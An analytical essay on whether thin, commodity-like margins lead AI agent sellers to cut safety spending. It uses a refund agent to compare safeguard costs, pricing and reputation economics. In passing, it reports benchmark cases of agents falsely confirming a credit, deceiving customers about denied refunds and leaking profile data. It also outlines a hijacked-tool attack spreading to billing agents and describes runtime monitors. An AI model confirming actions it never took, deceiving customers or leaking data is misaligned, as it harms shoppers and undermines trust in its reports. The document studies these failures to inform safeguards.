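# Thin Margins and the Safety of AI Agents: Do Commodity Markets Cut Spending on Safeguards?

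## What AI agents are and what it costs to make them safe

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, editing files or making payments, with little human direction at each step. One example is software that reads a complaint, looks up the order, decides that the shop owes the buyer $40 and sends the money. A chatbot that only explains the shop's returns policy is not an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly excludes simple chatbots and repeatedly uses refunds as an example.

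AI makes software cheaper to write and copy, so companies that sell agents may end up selling a commodity, a product that buyers see as interchangeable between sellers and choose mainly on price. Would those companies then spend less on keeping their agents from doing harm? For example, suppose a company sells online retailers a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and change account details. Stopping the agent from refunding the wrong person costs money, and someone has to decide whether to spend it.

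### The chain from model to shopper

The company in this example is a deployer: it builds an agent on a model and sells it, or runs it in its own business. It pays for access to a model provider, a company that trains a general AI model and sells access to it. The deployer's product belongs to the application layer, meaning the products built on top of AI models, as distinct from the models, chips and data centres beneath them. Next comes the business customer, here a retailer, and after the retailer come the people affected, mostly shoppers. (European law uses the words differently. In the EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the categories are model provider, system provider and deployer, and a company that only sells an agent would be a system provider.)

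Each company in the chain can prevent some failures but not others. The model provider shapes how the model behaves everywhere it is used. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data. The provider can fix this once, and more reliably than if every downstream company added its own overlapping filter. But the provider does not know the retailer's refund limit, so it cannot make the agent follow it.

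Much of what goes wrong at a refund desk is local in this sense. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six test tasks at an online shop's support desk. In one, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but the agent has no tool for issuing credits. A bad agent confirms the credit anyway. In another, two customer accounts look alike and the agent has to act on the right one. The deployer is best placed to catch both errors, for instance by making the software check that a credit exists before the message goes out. The deployer also decides what the agent sees, and an agent can't leak internal flags it has no access to. In a test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent wrote in its planning text that it should not reveal the internal flags on a customer's profile,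 then disclosed details from that profile in its reply.

The retailer also plays a part in making an agent safe. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent has a standing instruction never to tell a customer that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. An agent that follows this instruction deceives the customer. The retailer could prevent this simply by not giving such instructions, though a well-trained model might also refuse them and a careful deployer might forbid them.

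Some failures require mistakes in more than one place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from allied countries, describes an organisation that connects a third-party scheduling tool to its support agent without reviewing the tool's privileges. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the agent's outdated permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Nobody along the chain can see the whole system, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, and shoppers, who see the least of it, can do little except complain.

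### Who bears the harm

When the agent makes a mistake, the deployer can lose engineers' time and business, and may owe compensation under its contracts. Its customer, such as a retailer, may pay refunds it did not owe and get into trouble with regulators. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a British business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

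Third-party harm falls on people who are neither the seller nor the customer, and the market price does not reflect it. If an attacker hijacks the agent and uses it to email fraudulent links to strangers, those strangers had no say in which agent the retailer bought or how much it paid. Shoppers are harder to classify because they are outsiders to the sale of the agent but customers of the retailer. Part of their loss therefore comes back to the retailer as complaints, compensation and lost business. How much comes back depends on whether shoppers notice the harm, and one who is told that Finance has the request may simply give up.

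A retailer that builds its own agent is both deployer and customer, so it bears both of those losses, but this gives it no more reason to care about strangers. The same gap appears in formal models of the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) defines a downstream firm's profit as its sales minus production costs, safety-related costs, the fee for model access and its own safety investment. The safety-related costs are reputational losses and regulatory penalties, so harm that leads to neither does not reduce the firm's profit in the model.

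### Six safeguards and what they cost

Safety spending here means the money, speed or features a deployer gives up to make harmful agent actions rarer or less damaging. Government guidance and model providers' manuals broadly agree on the main safeguards, but the costs of those safeguards follow quite different patterns.

| Safeguard | In the refund agent | Main cost | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
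| Testing before release | Simulated tickets, some of them fraudulent | Fixed for each version | Later launch |
| Limits on access | Can refund an order, cannot export the customer list | Lost features | Fixed set-up |
| Approval by a person | Staff confirm refunds above a set sum | Rises with each risky task | Delay |
| Monitoring | Software checks actions and raises alarms | Rises with each task | Delay, good actions blocked |
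| Logs | A record of every step | Fixed set-up | Storage for each task, staff time to read |
| Undo and incident response | Off switch, reversal of wrong changes, staff on call | Fixed | Slower payouts if refunds wait in a queue |

Testing an agent costs about the same whether it later handles a thousand tickets or ten million, but the cost recurs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want evaluations throughout an agent's development, repeated with different tools and degrees of autonomy. Testing can also save money. OpenAI advises companies to build a first version on the most capable model, measure its performance, and then swap in smaller, cheaper models wherever the results are still acceptable. Without good tests, a deployer cannot tell whether a cheaper model still handles refunds properly.

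Limits on access are easy to write down, but organisations skimp on them because they reduce what the agent can do. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". Strict limits can ruin a product. *AgentSys* (2026) reports results for CaMeL, a defence that puts rigid constraints on what an agent may execute. None of the test attacks succeeded against it, but the agent completed only 30% of its ordinary tasks.

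Human approval is the most expensive safeguard per use. OpenAI recommends it for cancelled orders, large refunds and payments, at least until the agent has proved reliable. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's developer tools pause the run before a sensitive action and resume it only after someone approves or rejects the action. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends one minute on each request, approval adds 50 cents to every refund that needs it, and the shopper has to wait for the reviewer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, accepts that constant human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It also warns that reviewers tire of alerts and come to trust the machine too much, so it recommends training them and auditing their approvals, which adds to the cost.

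The available measurements of automated monitoring come from coding and other test tasks, not from refund desks. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to judge critical commands from a software-writing agent. It adds $0.0036 to each task, 38% of the agent's running cost, and lengthens the task from 60 seconds to 108. An earlier system in the same comparison, AgentSentinel, adds 364% because it calls a model about 64 times per task, compared with about eight for AgentBouncer. At the low end, *ClawGuard* (2026) reports about 5% more tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually bill. The experiments differ too much to rank the systems, but the spread suggests that the cost depends heavily on design. Even the most expensive system adds a few cents at most to tasks this cheap, far less than the cost of a minute of a person's time.

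Monitors also block legitimate work, and the amount can vary widely between settings. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small model to check each action before the agent carries it out. Across two test sets, it cut the rate of successful attacks by 77% while lowering the share of ordinary tasks completed by only 2.8 points. On a third set, built around harmful requests, completion of legitimate tasks dropped from 70.9% to 52.8%, a loss of about a quarter.

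A deployer can partly replace the cost of each check with an upfront cost. Training a specialised checking model is a fixed expense that makes each later check cheaper or faster, and *AgentBouncer* suggests it as a way to reduce overhead. Rules written in advance reduce overhead further because they need no model call. Both options favour a deployer that handles millions of tickets over one that handles thousands. Deployers can also choose when to run a check. OpenAI lets developers run it before the agent starts, which adds delay, or alongside the agent, which is faster but may waste work on a request that the check then rejects.

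Logging an agent's activity is more expensive than it looks because someone has to read the logs. Agents produce long chains of reasoning, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that the resulting records are large, often repetitive and hard to search for important information.

For undoing mistakes, the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency lists kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state in its standard for agents. An account change is easy to reverse if the old details survive, but a payment to a stranger's bank account is not. OpenAI therefore suggests rating each of an agent's tools by, among other things, how reversible its actions are and how much money they move. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that wrong writes and deletions consume few tokens and do disproportionate harm, so the deployer's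 usage bill doesn't show how serious a mistake was.

The six agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company under pressure to cut its price has reasons to put efficiency first, and how strong those reasons are depends on its margins.

### Three measures of profit

"Thin margins" can mean several things. One is a low gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs but before development, sales and overheads. Suppose the deployer handles a million tickets a year and charges $1.00 for each. If each ticket costs 30 cents for the model and hosting and 10 cents for automated checks and human approvals, the gross margin is 60%.

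The company has another 50 cents of costs per ticket. Of these, 20 cents go on work that must continue for as long as it supplies a good agent, such as repeat testing, support and on-call incident response. The other 30 cents pay back what it has already spent on building the agent and winning customers. Its net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs, is 10%.

The price premium is the amount by which price exceeds the running cost of supplying a good-quality unit. Running cost here is 60 cents, made up of 40 cents of direct cost and 20 cents of continuing work. It excludes money already spent, because the seller cannot recover that by stopping. That leaves a premium of 40 cents, which the seller loses on future sales if customers catch it cutting quality.

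Now let competition push the price down to 80 cents, with costs and volume unchanged.

| | Price of $1.00 | Price of $0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% |
| Net margin | 10% | −12.5% |
| Price premium | 40 cents | 20 cents |

The company loses 10 cents on every ticket even though its gross margin still looks healthy. It can keep operating because the price covers its running costs, but it is not recovering what it spent to build the product.

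The type of safety cost matters here. Dropping the checks and approvals would save the 10 cents a ticket that the company is losing, and a rival that never had them can charge 10 cents less from the start. Fixed costs per ticket depend on volume. The continuing work costs $200,000 a year, which is 20 cents a ticket at a million tickets and 2 cents at ten million, so a price that a large deployer can sustain may leave a small one unable to pay for testing. Cutting a test improves this year's accounts, though it doesn't lower the cost of serving the next ticket. When safeguards make the agent slower or limit its features, the company loses retailers to faster agents, but its accounts don't record this as safety spending.

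If the price per ticket falls because models get cheaper, automated checks get cheaper too, since most of them are model calls, but human review does not. A human approval that costs 50 cents takes half the revenue from a $1.00 ticket and all of it from a 50-cent ticket. This gives deployers a reason to replace human reviewers with software, even if the software is worse at catching bad refunds.

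The premium affects a different temptation, which is to cut safeguards and hope nobody notices. At a price of $1.00, a deployer that secretly drops its checks gains 10 cents a ticket now but risks losing 40 cents on every ticket it hopes to sell later. At 80 cents, it still gains 10 cents a ticket but risks only 20 cents on each later one.

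## Whether agent applications are becoming a commodity

In the last example, competition pushed the price of a refund agent from $1.00 a ticket to 80 cents. How far real prices fall depends on how close agents come to being a commodity. Buyers of a strict commodity all choose the cheapest seller, and when prices are equal they don't care which seller they buy from. Wheat of a given grade comes close to this, while business software has not for most of its history.

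### Price competition between identical products

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the extreme case in 1883. Suppose two deployers sell identical refund agents, and each pays 40 cents in direct costs for every ticket. Retailers can switch between them at no cost, and either deployer could handle the whole market. If both charge $1.00, each earns 60 cents on half of the tickets. If one drops its price to 99 cents, it wins all the tickets and earns 59 cents on each, which nearly doubles its profit. The other then has a strong incentive to charge 98 cents.

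Suppose two sellers charge the same price p, buyers want N tickets in total, and each extra ticket costs a seller c. Each seller earns (p − c)N/2 by sharing the market, but could earn almost (p − c)N by charging slightly less than the other. Undercutting is therefore more profitable at any price above c, so the only price that neither seller wants to change is c, which is 40 cents here.

Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate profit. At a price of 40 cents per ticket, the gross margin is zero, which leaves nothing to cover the deployers' other 50 cents of costs. Nobody who foresaw this would enter the market, so sellers try to avoid one of the conditions that lead to it.

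Small departures from those conditions restore some profit. If the second deployer's direct cost is 50 cents instead of 40, the first can charge just under 50 and keep almost 10 cents a ticket. If each can serve only half the market, undercutting wins no extra tickets and prices stay above cost. Switching costs also protect the current supplier. Suppose changing agents costs a retailer $100,000 in set-up and testing, and the retailer handles a million tickets a year. Over a one-year contract, that comes to 10 cents a ticket, so the current supplier can charge up to 10 cents more than a rival before the retailer leaves. Over a three-year contract, that premium falls to about 3 cents.

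### Why the model fits these conditions better than the application

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, think people worried about commodity AI should look at the model first. In *Up the Stack* (August 2026), they argued that model access meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that perform similarly, as customers can see from public benchmarks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough for a growing share of uses. The providers have similar costs and sell everywhere, so none has the local monopoly that protected some railways. Routing software lets customers send the same request to a different provider, which makes switching almost free.

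They conclude that the price of model access will drift towards the cost of running the model, and that providers cannot make up for the lower price by selling more. Forecasters expect investment in AI infrastructure to reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. At a net margin of 5%, recovering that sum over five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of world output.

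Prices have not yet fallen to the cost of supplying one more unit. A company that sold everything at that price would have nothing left for research or overheads, let alone profit, but Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The S-1, which a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes this loss to the company revaluing its notes as its own stock rose. Some of the revenue comes from applications, so the 11% does not isolate the margin on model access.

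Narayanan and Kapur answer that computing capacity is scarce for now, so the spare-capacity condition fails, and that each new generation of models still gives its maker something better to sell. They expect both to pass. A blogger who signs as Nicolas doubts that the second will. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) argues that although any fixed level of capability gets about ten times cheaper each year, a lab that keeps moving ahead is always selling something newer. The disagreement is largely about when progress will slow, which the 2026 accounts can't settle.

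Agent applications meet fewer of the conditions for a commodity. Two refund agents can run on the same model even if only one is connected to a retailer's order system, is set up to follow its returns rules and has passed tests on its old tickets. Narayanan and Kapur point out that business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because an extra copy costs almost nothing and partly because a system is hard to replace once a company depends on it. Agents can become equally hard to replace by accumulating memory, documents and custom workflows for each customer.

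Proprietary data is a stronger defence still, though it often belongs to someone other than the agent's developer. Salesforce sells the software in which many companies keep their customer records, including the deal histories and support tickets that an agent needs. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026), a *Fortune* commentary written with two colleagues, argues that this makes Salesforce the beneficiary of cheap models. A start-up whose agent only reads the records has no such protection, because Salesforce can sell an agent too.

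Switching may be getting easier. Alderson (2026) observes in *The great software IP writedown* that AI agents can now export a customer's data from one product and load it into another, even where the old supplier offers no decent export. That makes one part of switching cheaper, but the retailer in the example would still have to set permissions again, repeat its tests and retrain its staff.

Brand matters more when buyers cannot judge quality. A retailer can count the tickets an agent closes but will struggle to find out how many shoppers the agent wrongly turned away. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that some AI work, such as writing or judgement-heavy tasks, resembles legal advice in that clients cannot verify its quality even afterwards, so they pay for reputation and price competition weakens. A well-known deployer could then charge more without having a better agent.

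Spare capacity is the condition that agents meet best. A deployer rents computing power from a provider or a cloud company, so it can usually take on a large new customer within days, unless the provider itself runs short of capacity.

### Three pressures on a deployer's margins

AI can squeeze software margins in three ways. Cheaper development brings in new sellers, every task now carries a charge for using a model, and the companies that sell the models have begun to sell competing applications. A deployer can face any one of these pressures without the others.

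New companies can now enter the market quickly. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*, give the example of Lovable, whose product builds software from a plain description. With 146 employees, the company passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Copying existing products is also quick. Alderson describes a suite of clones of products from Excel to Photoshop. But he finds that selling to businesses is as slow as it ever was, and a product nobody has heard of puts little pressure on prices.

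Suppose that 20 of the 30 cents the deployer has to recover on each ticket went on building the agent, and that a newcomer with AI coding tools can build the same agent for 5 cents a ticket. The newcomer's full cost is then 75 cents a ticket, against 90 for the older company. Once enough newcomers arrive, the price can fall to 75 cents. The newcomers then break even, and the older company loses 15 cents a ticket.

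Traditional software costs very little to supply to one more user, so sellers could spend heavily to win customers. Paying for each model call changes this, as Nicolo (2026) explains in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software*. A customer who makes a hundred calls costs far more to serve than one who makes five, so a flat subscription can lose money on its heaviest users. Cheaper models do not necessarily help, because developers respond by making more calls per task.

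A business can improve even as its gross margin falls for this reason. Software that helps a human clerk handle a ticket might earn 20 cents per ticket and cost 4 cents to run, a gross margin of 80%. An agent that handles the whole ticket might charge $1.00 and cost 40 cents to run. Its gross margin is 60%, but it earns almost four times as much gross profit per ticket.

The third pressure is competition from the provider. Suppose the deployer pays 20 cents per ticket for model access that costs the provider 5 cents. With all other costs equal, the provider could sell its own refund agent at 85 cents and earn the same 10 cents that the deployer earns at $1.00. But it would lose its 15-cent profit on access for each ticket it took from a deployer using its model, so it would do better not to compete for that customer. If the deployer uses a rival's model, or might switch to one next month,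 the provider has much less to lose. Easy switching between models therefore gives providers a reason to sell applications, even though it hurts them as sellers of access.

| Change to the refund agent | Price | Gross margin | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | 60% | 10% |
| Newcomers with lower building costs set the price | $0.75 | 47% | −20% |
| Each ticket uses 10 cents more of model calls | $1.00 | 50% | 0% |
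| The provider sells its own agent | $0.85 | 53% | −6% |

In these invented figures, all three changes reduce the gross margin to about half, though one of them involves no price cut.

### How providers are moving into applications

Narayanan and Kapur expect providers to escape commodity competition by moving "up the stack" to products that customers cannot easily replace. Some of this shift has already happened. Most of OpenAI's revenue has long come from ChatGPT, its consumer and business product, rather than from selling access to developers. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from selling access in early 2026, but its coding agent, Claude Code, was growing fast. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of business coding at 54%. In June Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe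 as perhaps the first product from a major lab to work like a digital colleague instead of a tool. An agent that works in every team and remembers how the company operates would be very hard to replace.

Cursor, an AI coding tool, shows what this can do to an independent application company. It bought model access from companies whose coding products competed with its own. *SpaceX Buys Cursor for $60B* (2026), a summary by the marketing agency Digital Applied of spending data from the payments company Ramp, puts Cursor's market share at 26% in May 2026, down 15 points. That is weak evidence on its own, but it fits PitchBook's figure for Claude Code. Cursor tried to train its own model, and in June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* recounts that SpaceX had absorbed the model developer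 xAI in February and that xAI's Grok models had lagged behind their rivals. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, xAI would gain Cursor's records of how developers edit code, and Cursor would gain computing power and an owner able to finance it.

A price of about 15 times annual revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that coding applications are worthless commodities. It fits Narayanan and Kapur's view that the customers and their data are worth more than the software.

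Providers that move into applications also face companies that already serve the same customers. The records that would tie a business to a lab's agent are usually in systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, largely out of the lab's reach. Microsoft and Google can include an assistant in office software that a company already pays for, so it seems to cost nothing extra. On 2 December Salesforce announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT work with its customer records, after similar links with Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Salesforce says that its customers' existing permissions and controls carry over to these links (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Salesforce therefore keeps control of the data when customers use it through a provider's assistant.

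### Share prices and profits in 2026

Investors changed their minds about software several times during the year. The main US index of software and services shares lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April, according to the Reuters report *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications cheaply. The selling sped up after Anthropic released tools for complex legal, sales and marketing tasks, according to *Software Shares Survive the AI Retreat* (Herbert, 2026), a *Financial Times* article published in Arabic. Investors also had a worry unrelated to rival sellers. Many software companies charge per user and would lose revenue if AI shrank their customers' workforces (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*).

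By 6 October the index had recovered to its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5% for the year. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. By 26 November software shares were slightly down for the year again, after a technology sell-off that hit chipmakers hardest.

Individual companies differ widely from these averages. By Herbert's figures, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89% for the year, while Salesforce and Adobe had lost more than 30% and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had lost 58%. Share prices reflect guesses about profits years ahead, and those guesses can change sharply. Salesforce shares rose 23% in one day in August after a quarter in which sales grew only 6.4% excluding an acquisition, according to Bao, *Salesforce Soars 23%, Igniting a Software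 Rebound*, published by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. They fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 2 December, when the company reported a 13% rise in revenue but gave a weak forecast.

Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) puts Salesforce's operating margin at 22.8% for the quarter to October, up from 21.3% a year earlier. Net income fell 2.5% to $2.03 billion, which works out at a net margin of about 17%, down from about 20%. Informatica, a data company that Salesforce bought in late 2025, supplied $470 million of the quarter's $11.6 billion in revenue. Without it, revenue would have grown by roughly 8%.

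Salesforce's accounts are very weak evidence about the margins on agents, because the company mostly sells record-keeping software. Its agent product, Agentforce, had reached $1.5 billion of annual recurring revenue by August, according to Henriques, or about 3% of the $46 billion in sales that the company expects this financial year. A company in a price war would not normally raise its operating margin, but Salesforce's results show only that an established software business can hold its margins while AI spreads.

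Gross margins on AI products are much lower than the usual 75 to 85%. Nicolo cites a January 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which about 300 executives at software companies building AI products projected an average gross margin of 52% on those products for 2026, up from 41% in 2024. The venture capital firm Bessemer studied 20 of the fastest growers and found an average of about 25%, according to a Chinese report by the business outlet LatePost, Zhu (2026), *Users and Revenue, but AI Applications Are Not a Good Business*.

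Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter to January 2026 and had only recently turned positive by the spring, when annualised revenue had reached $2.7 billion, according to The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* (2026). Zhu puts the January-quarter margin at about −31% when the cost of serving free users is included.

That difference matters because companies do not all count these costs the same way. The Information found that some start-ups book part of their model bill as marketing, which raises their gross margin without changing their overall loss. Zhu gives the example of Perplexity, an AI search company that announced a gross margin of about 60% for 2024. It had counted about $33 million of computing costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development. With those costs included, the margin was negative. Application companies' reported margins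 are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Not all of this is price competition. Much of the gap is the cost of model calls, which each company would have to pay even if it had no rivals. The free usage is closer to a price war, since it cuts the price to zero. Kuse, a small maker of AI workspace software, gave each new user trial credits worth several dollars and lost so much that its founder deliberately slowed its growth. The ICONIQ average is rising, which suggests that prices are not collapsing towards cost, although the average relies on executives' forecasts for their own products.

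### Which agents are most exposed

The sellers most exposed to commoditisation are those whose product a customer could reproduce with a general-purpose model and little continuing effort. Erten (2026) proposes this test in *How AI Applications Earn Their Premium*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tools that draft marketing copy, summarise meetings or answer routine questions from a help page can all be reproduced this way. Their sellers have little proprietary data and few connections to the customer's systems, and buyers can try a rival in an afternoon. An investor quoted by Zhu says that 95% of the customers of a typical software subscription pay again the next month, and that renewal rates for AI applications are far lower. Sellers of easily reproduced tools also have the smallest price premium to lose if a customer catches them cutting safeguards.

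Coding agents do harder work but are also at risk of becoming a commodity, for different reasons. Developers can try several on the same code, tests quickly reveal many of the errors, and the model providers have made this market a priority. Cursor's sales grew rapidly, but it still struggled to earn a gross profit.

The refund agent falls somewhere in between. A small shop on a standard e-commerce platform needs little custom work, and if sellers charge per resolved ticket, it can easily compare their prices. However, Narayanan and Kapur warn that a vendor paid this way may close tickets without solving the problem. A large retailer with old payment systems and unusual rules would find switching much more expensive. Independent sellers also compete with companies that already hold retailers' customer data. Salesforce bought the customer-service start-up Fin for $3.6 billion and has agreed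 to buy another, Cresta, for $2.7 billion, so a retailer that already keeps its records with Salesforce may soon see little reason to shop around.

Security firms and companies that hold essential records look least exposed. Security firms' customers are spending more because they fear AI-assisted attacks. But both groups' protection may weaken. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test for software shares could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software companies.

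## How profit margins can pay for safety

A company that earns a good margin on its refund agent can afford careful checks, but it can also pay the money out to its owners, so higher profit does not necessarily lead to more care. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, a study of American airlines, drew on three economic theories of how profit affects safety. A company may stay careful to protect the future profits that its reputation will bring. It may want to spend more on safety but lack the cash. Or it may be so close to failure that it gives little weight to the future. The theories depend on different kinds of profit, so a thin margin can matter a great deal under one and very little under another.

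### Reputation and the price premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep sellers honest without courts. In their model, nobody enforces contracts, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and buyers cannot tell a good product from a minimal one before they pay. Buyers can only respond to cheating by taking their business elsewhere. If a seller cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never again pay that seller the price of a good product.

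Even so, sellers cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good quality. A seller that earns no profit on future sales has nothing to lose if those sales stop, so it gains by cheating. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than minimum quality. Good products reach the market only if the price exceeds the costs a seller could avoid by shutting down, and the margin is large enough that the lost future profits outweigh the gain from cheating.

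In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) calculates how large that premium must be. In his simplest case, buyers learn the true quality one period after they buy, and the premium equals the interest rate multiplied by the cost a seller saves by cutting quality. He gives safety features as an example of features that are hard to detect even after purchase. A seller can get away with cutting these for longer, so the premium must be larger, and Shapiro divides the interest rate by the chance that buyers observe the true quality in any one period.

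The same result takes only a few lines for an AI agent. Suppose a deployer handles the same number of tasks every month and earns a price premium of m on each. Skipping a safeguard saves s per task. In any month when the deployer skips it, there is a chance d that customers find out, and then they all leave for good. The monthly discount rate is r, so a dollar next month is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today. The premiums that the deployer expects from next month onwards are then worth, per task,

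m/(1 + r) + m/(1 + r)² + m/(1 + r)³ + … = m/r

Skipping the safeguard this month gains s and brings a chance d of losing m/r. The deployer therefore stays careful if d × m/r is at least s, which means

m ≥ r × s / d

A deployer that plans to skip the safeguard every month until someone notices faces the same threshold. It would earn m + s per task until exposure, and those earnings are worth (m + s)(1 + r)/(r + d). Keeping the safeguard is worth m(1 + r)/r, which is more whenever m exceeds r × s / d.

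Suppose an agent costs 35 cents a task to run without a safeguard and 45 cents with it, so a seller saves 10 cents a task by skipping it. Suppose also that the discount rate is 1% a month, or nearly 13% a year, and that a seller who skips the safeguard has a 2% chance of being exposed each month. The premium over the 45-cent cost must then be at least 0.01 × 10 / 0.02 = 5 cents, so the lowest price that gives the seller enough reason to keep the safeguard is 50 cents.

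At that price the future premiums are worth $5.00, so a 2% chance of losing them means an expected loss of 10 cents, which equals what the deployer would save by skipping the safeguard. At 46 cents the premium is 1 cent, the future premiums are worth $1.00, and the expected loss is only 2 cents. The deployer now does better by skipping the safeguard, even though 46 cents covers the full cost of careful service. If a missing safeguard becomes five times as easy to spot, raising the chance of exposure to 10% a month, the expected loss returns to 10 cents, and a fifth of the original premium is enough to make the safeguard worth keeping.

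The refund agent described earlier costs 60 cents a ticket to run, including 10 cents for checks and approvals. With the same 1% discount rate and 2% chance of exposure, dropping the checks would be worthwhile only if the price fell below 65 cents. The deployer needs 90 cents a ticket to recover its development costs. A price war could therefore cost investors a lot of money without giving the deployer a reason to cheat its customers.

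Klein and Leffler also thought that buyers would refuse to pay less than the price that sustains quality. A retailer that knows a careful agent needs a price of 50 cents would suspect that one offered at 46 cents was less careful. Allen (1984), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, describes markets where no company undercuts its rivals, because buyers would realise that the lower price made poor quality more profitable. If markets for agents worked this way, competition would stop lowering the price once further cuts would threaten care.

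That argument works only if buyers know what care costs. A retailer comparing the two offers can't easily tell whether the cheaper deployer skips its checks or has found a cheaper model. Klein and Leffler accept that buyers are usually unsure about costs, and suggest that they look for conspicuous spending instead. An expensive advertising campaign makes financial sense only if the seller expects to earn a premium for years, so it is some evidence that the seller has a lot to lose.

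### What happens after exposure

The result depends most on the assumption that exposure ends all sales. Klein and Leffler rule out sellers who reopen under a new name and customers who never hear of the exposure or who forgive it. If a deployer loses only a share f of its sales after exposure, the necessary premium becomes r × s / (d × f). When half the customers stay, the premium in the example rises from 5 cents to 10.

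The switching costs that let a deployer charge more also keep its customers from leaving after exposure. If those costs allow a price of 60 cents, which includes a premium of 15 cents, but only a fifth of customers would leave, the deployer would need a premium of 25 cents to stay careful. A rival whose customers could all leave freely would need only 5 cents. A high margin that comes from lock-in is a much weaker protection than one that customers pay for trust.

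Careful deployers also get blamed, because an agent with good checks still makes mistakes and a retailer may not know whether a wrong refund was bad luck or negligence. If careful deployers lose their customers with chance a each month and careless ones with chance b, the condition becomes m ≥ s × (r + a)/(b − a). Wrongful blame raises the required margin because it makes a good reputation less durable and narrows the gap between a and b. Deployers still have an incentive to be careful, though. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use, and found that good sellers still end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied.

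| Change to the example | Premium needed | Lowest price that sustains care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| Exposure chance of 10% a month | 1 cent | 46 cents |
| Exposure costs half of sales | 10 cents | 55 cents |
| Careful sellers lose all sales with a 1% chance each month, careless ones with 3% | 10 cents | 55 cents |
| Sales grow by 0.5% a month | 2.5 cents | 47.5 cents |
| Sales shrink by 1% a month | 10 cents | 55 cents |
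| A careless seller can double its sales | 20 cents | 65 cents |

Klein and Leffler point out in a footnote that a growing company has more future business at stake than its present sales suggest. The rapid growth of the market for AI agents should therefore strengthen the incentive to spend on safety, at least for companies that expect to keep their share of it.

The last row is more worrying, because a seller that has decided to cheat wants to sell as much as it can before anyone notices. Klein and Leffler thought this would seldom defeat the mechanism, since most producers' costs rise steeply when they expand. With an interest rate of 5% and certain exposure after one period, a high enough premium can restrain a cheat unless it adds more than 20 times its honest output. The limit is much lower when exposure takes longer. With a 2% monthly chance of exposure and a 1% discount rate, no premium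 can restrain a cheat that triples its sales. Klein and Leffler conclude that reputation is unlikely to protect quality where a cheat can expand output cheaply, as a deployer that rents its computing power can. The deployer's main obstacle is demand, because it has to persuade more retailers to sign up, and if it cuts its price to win them, it earns less from cheating.

### Why a company with no profit can still have a premium

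In Klein and Leffler's model, competition removes the extra profit from selling a careful agent above cost, but the price premium remains. The profit attracts newcomers, who cannot win customers with a lower price because buyers distrust it. They spend money on their brands instead, until that spending uses up the whole value of the premium.

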